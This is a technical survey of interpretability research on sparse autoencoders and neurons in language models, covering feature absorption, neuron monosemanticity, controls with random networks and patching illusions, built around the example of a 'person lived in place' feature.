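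Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which the narrow concept never occurs without the broad one. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder's feature for the broader concept failed to activate where the narrower one was present. Residence concepts form such hierarchies, since living in Paris implies living somewhere. Absorption may also explain why the Arabic-script feature missed some instances of "al-", since another feature was active in exactly those places.

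Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. When more features were allowed to be active, they found more of the true cases but also responded to more wrong ones. The researchers concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity probably won't solve the problem.

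### Larger dictionaries that recover the general feature

A more optimistic account comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's state for a text x is a sum of a few basic directions, or atoms, from a very long list:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + ... + z_M(x)a_M

Here a₁ to a_M are the atoms, and z₁(x) to z_M(x) are their strengths in text x. At most K strengths are above zero for any one text. If the texts are varied enough, the list of atoms is unique in the sense that any shorter list that still describes every text exactly would need at least 2K atoms for some texts.

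A person who saw a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree", but would then struggle to describe a tree in a field. Similarly, a single feature for "lived in Paris" is efficient only until the model has to represent people who lived in other places.

A real dictionary is much smaller than the full list, so Peng and colleagues asked which atoms it would find. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary with m features recovers atom i if

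p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where p_i is the share of texts that contain the atom, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms less common than the m-th. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the threshold, but the common ones stay. A general residence atom should therefore appear early and persist, with "lived in Warsaw" joining it much later. The theorem guarantees only a small part of a dictionary, although in simulations the method recovered far more.

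Peng and colleagues tested whether sparse dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different texts, learn the same features. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. Principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, gave an overlap of at most 15 percent.

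They also checked whether large dictionaries recover broad and narrow concepts together, using hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level of all three hierarchies, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features recovered the concepts best. The table covers three dictionaries for one of the models. It shows how often the best feature for the beginning "a" was active on cases with each longer beginning.

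| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the general "a" direction, much as the Paris feature does above. In the largest dictionary, the general feature reappeared alongside the narrow ones.

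Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three atoms: pet, dog and cat. A dictionary with room for one feature learns "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately. If residence works the same way, a general "lived in" feature could disappear from medium-sized dictionaries and come back in large ones.

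But size may not be the main factor. The largest dictionaries could use 128 features per text and the smallest only 32. When the small ones could also use 128, the dip in the middle disappeared. Peng and colleagues suspect that too tight a limit on active features causes most splitting, and that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had this problem. This fits much of what Chanin and colleagues measured, including more absorption in sparser dictionaries, but not their pessimism about fixing it.

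The two groups studied different kinds of model, so their results don't settle the disagreement. An embedding of a whole text has no separate state at "in" or "Paris", so researchers can't use it to tell whether a feature predicts a place or detects the completed pattern. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream a natural next place to test their theory.

### The return to neurons

While some researchers tried to improve dictionaries, others rechecked whether neurons were as poor an alternative as they had seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two as building blocks of circuits, small sets of units that together carry out a task. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its average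 and checked whether the model still chose correctly. Then they did the same to the units inside the circuit, which should destroy the ability.

In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of the whole MLP layer, which adds together the contributions of all the neurons. Using each neuron's own activation made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each unit's importance removed the remaining difference.

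Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example, in which a model must get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose labels made particular sense, in groups for Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and so on. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is quite close to what one would hope to find for residence, with some neurons for places and others for the kind of answer required. However, Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

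Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous examples. From a preliminary check of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are still unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a gated neuron has two.

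He thinks many neurons that look polysemantic started by detecting one pattern and gradually came to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron that started with "lived in" could similarly come to detect "resided in" and "made her home in". Its examples would look unrelated only to someone who expected them all to share a phrase.

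Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job. He would presumably count the three meanings that *NeuronScope* gave the "Rolla" neuron as one job with offshoots. The figure also depends on the cut-off for weak activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) found that even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept were polysemantic, but that different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation. A neuron could therefore respond strongly to "lived in" and moderately to something else.

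Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the technical study behind Cammarata's essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare role connected with tornadoes.

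AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 95 percent of the time, though against random text, which is an easy comparison. In a harder test, replacing a switched-off neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions therefore account for much of what the neurons do, at least when the activations are strong.

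*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines neurons' outputs as well as the inputs that activate them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. It seems polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the token "John". The neuron's automatically generated label doesn't mention John.

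Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that each fact is spread over many neurons, most of them related to it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed push on the model's state that is applied only in certain contexts. A template neuron for residence might work this way, pushing towards place names after any mention that someone lived somewhere.

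### Objections to neurons and the remaining case for dictionaries

The strength of these results depends partly on the texts used to obtain them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what Goodfire's texts contained and whether the findings would hold for gibberish, attempts to trick the model, or patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A residence neuron might similarly seem to respond only to residence when tested on biographies, but behave differently with invented people or sentences that give a dozen addresses in a row.

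The result may also depend on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the shared expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep at every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

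The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so that is about 4,600 neurons per layer for a single token. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had fewer than 300 active features per token at the one layer they covered. This comparison is rough, since the models differ and those dictionaries don't capture everything in the model's state. Still, it suggests why people who want a short list of what a model represents when it reads "Marie Curie lived in Paris" might prefer a dictionary.

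Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who replied to Cammarata's essay, still thinks superposition is more likely than not. Models seem to do more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, and he doesn't see how they could do this if every neuron had only one meaning. He also distrusts explanations based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, because such explanations can be plausible but incomplete. Cammarata found no superposition in some experiments that shrank a layer to ten neurons. Heimersheim would not have expected any there, because superposition works well only with many neurons.

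He separates the claim that a model can store more concepts than its state has dimensions from the claim that its neurons can compute more functions than there are neurons. Both are often called superposition. Clean neurons would be evidence mainly against the second claim, so a dictionary could still be the better way to read the residual stream even if Cammarata is right about MLP layers.

Neither side can rely on plausible labels alone. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce convincing explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. If a "lived in" feature also appeared in an untrained model, it would be evidence about English or the method, not about what the model learned.

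### What each view predicts for residence

If Peng and colleagues are right, a general residence feature should appear in dictionaries of many sizes and in dictionaries trained on different texts. Large enough dictionaries should also have features for particular kinds of residence, and the general feature should still activate on those cases. If the general feature instead keeps splitting into narrower features, even when many features can be active at once, then "person lived in place" is probably one of many ways to divide up the same sentences.

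The work on neurons suggests looking at outputs first. On Shone and Dunlap's account, a neuron might promote place names after "lived in", "flew to" and "headquartered in". Its inputs would look mixed, and "person lived in place" would describe only one of the contexts where it promotes place names. On Cammarata's account, a neuron could respond most strongly to residence and more weakly to births and house moves. The user-labelled neuron that responds to "resident" in "Campbell resident David D'Amico" fits this view quite well, since it seems to have one function that covers many different words.

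If Heimersheim is right, many neurons together represent where a person lived, and each of them also has other functions. Switching off any one of them would then barely affect how the model processes residence, while changing the right combination would affect it a lot.

Researchers could compare these predictions by taking a sparse feature, such as 15860 in Gemma-2-9B, and measuring how much each neuron in earlier layers contributes along the feature's encoder direction. If a handful of neurons contribute most of the total, the feature mainly relabels something already visible in those neurons, but if hundreds each contribute a little, it captures something that no single neuron would show. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, so much of the total could come from them.

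## How can one test that a feature is specific to the template?

Suppose a researcher has found a unit whose strongest examples all look like "Marie Curie lived in Paris". More examples of the same kind won't show whether the unit activates only on the whole pattern, because they leave out sentences on which it was inactive or only weakly active. A better test is to choose sentences in advance, run the model on them and record the unit's activation at every token.

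### Sentences that change one thing

The table lists seven such sentences. Each is compared with "Marie Curie lived in Paris" unless its row gives a different comparison. Tom Arkwell is an invented name.

| Test sentence | If the unit is active, this rules out ... | If it is inactive, this rules out ... |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie resided in Paris. | that it needs the word "lived" | that it represents residence in any wording |
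| Paris was home to Marie Curie. | that it needs the person to come before the place | that it represents residence in any wording |
| Tom Arkwell lived in Paris. | that it needs a person the model knows from training | that any person will do |
| Marie Curie worked in Paris. | that it is specific to residence | that a person and a place are enough |
| The wolves lived in Canada. (Compare: Marie Curie lived in Canada.) | that it needs a person | that "lived in" and a place are enough |
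| Marie Curie lived in poverty. | that it needs a place | that a person and "lived in" are enough |
| Marie Curie never lived in Tokyo. (Compare: Marie Curie lived in Tokyo.) | that it represents Curie as having lived there | that the wording is enough, whether or not the sentence affirms it |

A unit for the template should be active on the sentences about Arkwell and Tokyo and inactive on those about working, wolves and poverty. The first two sentences show whether it responds to this wording or to residence in general.

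The test should compare activations at the last word, where the pattern is complete. For "lived in poverty", the activations cannot differ before that word.

Two of the rows need an extra check. "The wolves" differs from "Marie Curie" both in not referring to a person and in being a plural common noun. "The nurses lived in Canada" separates these differences, since its subject is a plural common noun that refers to people. "Never" comes between the name and the verb, so a unit that is inactive there may only need the name and verb to be adjacent. "Marie Curie once lived in Tokyo" would test that.

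One sentence per row is too few. With 20 people and 20 places, the researcher can compare averages and look for unexpected gaps. If the unit is active for Warsaw and Tokyo but not for Paris, a narrower feature may have absorbed the Paris cases. *DECODE* (2026) points out that a feature with such exceptions looks good when researchers evaluate it alone, so they have to check which other features are active at "Paris".

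Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied similar tests to features that supposedly represent reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated worked-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning. These words alone raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination.

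For 248 of the remaining features, a language model searched for counterexamples. It wrote texts that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't activate it. None of the 248 features passed. The same test for a residence feature would insert "lived in" into a recipe and rewrite biographies to avoid the phrase. The search may be too strict, because a language model with ten rounds of attempts can probably find exceptions for almost any unit. Running it on a unit whose meaning is clear would show how strict it is.

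Ma and colleagues also give a reason to expect features for fixed phrases rather than meanings. To illustrate their argument with made-up numbers, suppose the phrase "lived in" contributes a vector of length 1 along a single direction. The meaning of residence, which people express in many ways, also contributes a vector of length 1, but spread over 100 directions with 0.1 in each. If the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, the sparsity penalty reduces every activation by a fixed amount, say 0.15, and sets any that would fall below zero to zero. The phrase keeps an activation of 0.85, and all 100 activations for the meaning become zero. Real dictionaries are messier, but the example shows how one could contain a clear "lived in" feature even if the model also represents residence.

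### Testing all three parts together

The contrast sentences show which parts of the pattern matter, but they are weaker evidence of whether the unit responds only when all the parts are present. A unit that added together separate responses to a person, "lived" and a place would also become less active whenever a part was missing.

A factorial design tests every combination of the parts. In the table below, "the wolves" replaces the person, "waited" replaces the verb of residence and "silence" replaces the place. The other columns show the activations of five made-up units.

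| Sentence | Sum of three responses | "Lived" and a place | At least two parts | All three parts | Any part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie lived in Canada. | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Marie Curie lived in silence. | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Marie Curie waited in Canada. | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| The wolves lived in Canada. | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Marie Curie waited in silence. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
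| The wolves lived in silence. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The wolves waited in Canada. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The wolves waited in silence. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Three-way interaction** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row comes from this formula, where a is the unit's activation, P stands for the person, V for the verb and L for the place:

interaction = a(PVL) − a(PV) − a(PL) − a(VL) + a(P) + a(V) + a(L) − a(none)

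The interaction is the part of the response to the full pattern that single parts and pairs of parts can't explain. For the unit that sums three responses, it is 3 − 6 + 3 − 0 = 0. The units for "at least two parts" and "all three parts" are the two neurons from the first worked example, with offsets of −1.5 and −2.5. Only the "all three parts" neuron has an interaction above zero.

The interaction alone can mislead. The unit in the last column has the highest interaction, yet it is equally active on seven of the eight sentences. A template unit should have a positive interaction and also be close to zero on the seven sentences that don't fit the full template. With many names, verbs and places, the researcher can calculate the interaction separately for each set of eight sentences and check whether it is reliably positive.

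One can also calculate the interaction before the unit applies its threshold. For the "all three parts" neuron, the input to the ReLU is a sum, so its interaction is zero. The ReLU then turns that sum into a conjunction, as a step in the model's own computation. A sparse feature also has a threshold, but it belongs to the autoencoder, which is not part of the language model. If the interaction appears only after that threshold, the autoencoder may have created the conjunction.

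### How often the unit is right in ordinary text

A unit can do well on all these sentences and still be active mostly on something else, because the pattern is rare. Suppose it occupies 1 token in 10,000, and the unit is active on 90 percent of those tokens and on only 0.05 percent of all others. In 10 million tokens, there are:

- 1,000 tokens of the pattern, of which 900 activate the unit
- 9,999,000 other tokens, of which about 5,000 activate it

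Only 900 of the roughly 5,900 activations are the pattern, or about 15 percent. In general, if p is the share of tokens that belong to the pattern, s the share of those on which the unit is active, and f the share of all other tokens on which it is active, then

share of activations that are the pattern = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

To raise this to 90 percent, f would have to fall from 0.05 percent to 0.001 percent, or one token in 100,000. A few dozen contrast sentences are too few to measure a rate that low. The researcher needs millions of tokens of ordinary text and should sample the unit's activations on it at random, rather than taking only the strongest. It makes sense to sample weak, medium and strong activations separately, since the strong ones may be much purer, as they were for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature.

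The same arithmetic gives a quick check on catalogue entries that have no texts. The full pattern is probably rarer than one in 10,000 tokens, given that GPT-2's feature for "lived" was active on about 1.5 tokens in 10,000. Even at one in 10,000, the pattern could account for at most 2 percent of the activations of feature 15860 in Gemma-2-9B, which is active on 0.485 percent of tokens. At the same rate, feature 70684 in Gemma-2-27B would miss at least a fifth of the pattern, because it is active on only 0.008 percent of tokens.

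Misses are hard to find by looking at activations. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it for ten more of the same kind, without telling it the feature's label. They checked how many of the new texts activated the feature. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 features with high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

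People who compared the new texts with the originals, without knowing which were which, rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that had activated it. The quality of the new texts therefore does not explain the failures. Tian and colleagues had to leave out nearly four fifths of the features they sampled, mainly because these were too rare or depended on more context than a short excerpt provides. A residence feature could easily be excluded for the same reasons.

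Even a label that passes all of these checks may fit other features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls this "collision", the reverse of polysemanticity, because many features share one explanation. The researcher should test the rest of the dictionary on the same sentences and count how many features pass.

### The BERT illusion

All these tests depend on the choice of text. The classic demonstration is by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia sentences and novels. For each sentence, they took BERT's final vector at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They call each of the 768 numbers in that vector a neuron, so the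 word does not refer here to a component of an MLP layer.

On the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs, such as one about Eric Clapton's "Angel". On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each set of sentences suggests an obvious label for the neuron, but the three labels are unrelated.

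To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look at each of 87 sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, and some random sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

| Type of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
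|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A random direction was as likely as a neuron to look meaningful. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. For the random Wikipedia sentences, annotators listed patterns such as "settlement history" and "named locations", which they did not list for the questions or the novels. Similarly, someone who studied a direction only on encyclopedia articles could label it "person lived in place" even if it had no particular connection to residence.

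Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The four sources occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along any direction will differ from source to source. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction often resemble each other. And people are good at finding patterns, some more than others (one annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6).

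They also found that some directions have a stable meaning. They divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. This was true for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs in each source, and for 1.9 percent in all four. A pair would almost never show this pattern in all four by chance. So a unit can have a meaning that holds across different kinds of text, but most patterns that look consistent in one kind don't hold in all of them.

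Later studies, described below, confirm the part about random directions. It is less certain how often labels change between sources with current methods. The original result covers only 25 neurons and concerns whole-sentence vectors in one model that reads in both directions. Sparse features respond at individual tokens, and researchers now often check weak activations as well as strong ones. Still, testing on several sources takes little effort, and a residence unit should pass the same tests on biographies, novels, news and forum posts before anyone trusts its label.

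### Random directions and untrained networks

Random directions are the simplest control. The researcher draws many of them with the same length as the unit's read vector, sets a threshold for each so that it is active as often as the unit, and runs the same sentences on all of them. If a sizable fraction also pass, the test is too easy.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on whole dictionaries. They trained three versions of sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One kept the write directions at their random starting values, another kept the read directions at theirs, and a third let the write directions move only a limited distance. These dictionaries scored almost as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and did about equally well when the researchers used them to edit what the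 model represents (0.73 compared with 0.72).

These results make a good score weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. They don't show that ordinary features are random, because the other parts of the autoencoder could still learn in each version. In the third, the write directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which lets training determine up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length.

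Korznikov and colleagues also trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, although they reproduced 71 percent of the variation in the data. Such an autoencoder might miss a pattern that occupies 1 token in 10,000.

A second control replaces the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of features from each, then used the labels to judge whether marked tokens in a text had activated the feature. In the larger models, labels for the random copies predicted activation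 about as well as labels for the trained ones.

This is probably because a random network still treats each word consistently. The token "lived" starts with the same vector every time, and random layers don't erase that consistency. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, the scores fell to about chance.

One clear difference was that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random copies kept responding to one token or a few. An untrained network should therefore contain plenty of units for "lived", so finding one in a trained model is little evidence of what the model learned. A unit that responds only when a person, "lived" and a place are all present would be stronger evidence. But random attention also carries information from earlier words, so one should also run the factorial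 test on the random copy to see how large an interaction arises without training.

Méloux and colleagues propose turning such comparisons into a formal test. The researcher repeats the analysis on B random networks and counts how many give a result at least as strong as the real one. If none does, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. Versions that need less computation randomise only some of the layers, or rotate the residual stream at one layer. A researcher could also keep the trained token vectors and randomise the rest, as Heap and colleagues did in one variant, to show how much of a unit's response comes from the words alone.

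*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Searching a dictionary for a residence feature can produce false positives in the same way. Out of 16,384 features, about 819 would pass a test at the 0.05 level by chance. The simplest safeguard is to find the candidate with one set of sentences and test it with another.

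### Switching the unit off

So far the tests concern what activates a unit. Ablation tests whether the model uses it.

Equally selective features can differ in how much they affect the model's output. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) examined ten neurons in the image model CLIP that each responded very selectively to one concept. Their selectivity scores were nearly identical, but they differed in their effects on the model's output and in their robustness to image distortion. Bocini chose the neurons for high selectivity, so their similar scores are unsurprising, but the differences in their effects are still a good reason to measure effects separately from selectivity.

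For residence, the researcher should check the probability of place names if the unit is active at "in", and the probability of the words after "Paris" if it is active at "Paris".

The effect of switching off the unit after "lived in" should be compared with its effect after near misses such as "worked in". It should also be compared with the effect of switching off random units from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly, and have write vectors of similar length. In a made-up example, switching off the unit lowers the log-probability of the correct place by 0.30 after "lived in" and by 0.25 after "worked in", while switching off matched random units lowers both by 0.02. The unit clearly matters for predicting places, but only 0.05 of the 0.30 drop is specific to residence. Liu and colleagues' results from deactivating relation neurons need the same comparisons.

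A small effect is harder to interpret, because other parts of the model may compensate for the removed feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that respond to a single word, where it is obvious what switching one off should do. Removing such features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer tested. But the damage varied with the type of dictionary. With dictionaries from the LlamaScope collection, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98 percent of the time.

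They couldn't explain this by the dictionaries' activation function, and suspect some other difference in training. If results for such simple features depend on the dictionary's training, results for a residence feature probably do too. A researcher who finds no effect should try switching off several similar features together before concluding that the model doesn't use them.

### When patching activates a dormant pathway

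In activation patching, a more targeted experiment, the researcher runs the model on one text, saves part of its internal state, and inserts it while the model processes another text. If a part saved from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", that part seems to encode the tower's location.

It is also possible to patch a single direction. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let x_A and x_B be the model's states on the two texts. The patched state is

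x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

Patching along v changes only the state's component in that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a patch can succeed even when the model does not use v to represent what differs between the texts.

A toy model with three numbers in its state shows how. The first number is 1 if the text says where someone lived and 0 otherwise. The second is a copy of the first that no later layer reads. The third is always 0, but later layers would react to it if it changed. The output is

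output = 1 × first + 0 × second + 2 × third

A text about residence has the state (1, 1, 0) and an output of 1. Any other text has the state (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. Patching from the first text into the second along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, which combines the unread number with the dormant one, gives the state (0, 0.5, 0.5) and an output of 1.

The patch has worked perfectly without changing the first number, the only one that the model uses. The second number, a copy of the first, supplies the difference between the texts, and the third produces the effect. Patching either of these alone does nothing, because no later layer reads the second and the third is 0 in both texts.

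Makelov and colleagues found real cases of this. In GPT-2 small, they studied unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands something over, so the right next word is "Mary". They used optimisation to find a direction in one MLP layer that would make the model favour "John". Patching that direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for "Mary". When they took out the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, patching removed only 13.5 percent. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary", so the layer was not really carrying the information.

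The illusion also occurs with places. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knew, from eight relations, and searched for directions that would replace one answer with the other, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Many of these patches succeeded, but the effect disappeared once they removed the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP layer did almost nothing. A search for a "lived in" direction could produce the same result. Each such patch also has an equivalent small change to the layer's weights, so a researcher can successfully edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

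Patching doesn't always mislead. Patching a direction that the researchers found in GPT-2 small's residual stream removed 140.7 percent of the preference for "Mary", so the model usually switched to "John". Without the direction's disconnected part, the patch still removed 127.5 percent, and patching the whole stream at that point removed 123.6 percent. The researchers recommend working in the residual stream, because no later layer can get the information by another route. They also checked which earlier attention heads wrote to the direction. A similar check for a residence direction could test whether earlier layers write to it when the model reads a sentence such as "Marie Curie lived in Paris" with no patch.

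## Do models have separate units for the relation, the person and the place?

A model could have separate units for the person, the relation and the place in "person lived in place" without having a unit for the whole pattern. Several of these simpler units would then be active on "Marie Curie lived in Paris", and a researcher could easily mistake one of them for a unit that represents the whole pattern. Researchers have looked for units tied to relations, particular people and places, but in separate studies and mostly in different models.

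### Neurons for a relation

Liu and colleagues searched for relation neurons in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. They used twelve relations with more than 300 facts each, but did not include residence or birthplace. The closest are the city of a company's headquarters and the country or continent of a landmark. The others include a person's mother, a person's occupation and a star's constellation.

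They turned each fact into a question, such as "The headquarters of Cadillac are in the city of?", and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. For each relation, they compared its questions with four times as many questions about other relations. They averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens of a question, then ranked the neurons by how well this average distinguished the relation's questions from the others.

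The ranking uses a measure called average precision. To calculate it, sort the questions from the highest activation to the lowest. At each question about the target relation, work out what share of the questions so far are about that relation. The average of these shares is the score. In this made-up example, the target relation is headquarters:

| Question about ... | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
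|---|---|---|---|
| the headquarters of Cadillac | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| the headquarters of Nokia | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| the CEO of Nokia | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| the country of Namba Station | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| the mother of Demi Moore | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| the father of Ronald Reagan | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| **Average precision** | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

For neuron A, the headquarters questions come first and second, so the shares are 1/1 and 2/2. For neuron B they come first and fourth (1/1 and 2/4), and for neuron C fifth and sixth (1/5 and 2/6).

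The score depends only on the order of the activations, so a neuron with tiny activations can get a perfect score even if it hardly affects the model. Neuron C is least active on the headquarters questions, so it ranks last even though it separates them perfectly from the others. Llama-2 has gated neurons, so some with important negative activations may rank too low.

Liu and colleagues also use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to mean a column of any of the three weight matrices in an MLP layer, so the two read vectors of a gated neuron count separately. By this definition, the smaller model has 835,584 neurons. Liu and colleagues treat the 3,000 with the highest scores for a relation, or 0.36 percent of the total, as that relation's neurons. Most of these are in the middle layers.

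### Switching relation neurons off

Liu and colleagues set all 3,000 neurons to zero and asked the model 50 new questions about the same relation. None of the companies, people or landmarks in these questions had appeared in the questions used to find the neurons. Accuracy still fell for most relations, so the neurons can't all be tied to particular names. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference, but this is a weak comparison because many of them are probably inactive on these questions.

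The largest effect was on questions about which country a landmark is in. With the 3,000 neurons for this relation turned off, the 13-billion-parameter model got all of these questions wrong, which happened for no other relation in either model. Its accuracy also fell on several other relations that involve location. Accuracy on those relations fell much less in the 7-billion-parameter model.

The neurons seem to compensate for each other. The smaller model still answered five headquarters questions and six landmark-country questions correctly with 1,000 neurons switched off, but got them wrong with 3,000 off. When Liu and colleagues switched off only the additional 2,000, the model got all eleven right. Across the twelve relations, it got only 25 of 103 such questions wrong with just the additional 2,000 off. Switching off a single residence neuron might therefore change nothing, even if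 the model normally uses it.

The number of neurons a relation depends on varies a great deal. In the smaller model, switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80 to 50 percent, and accuracy on the instrument a musician plays fell by a similar amount. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with few possible answers depend on fewer neurons. If so, residence should depend on many, since people live in thousands of towns.

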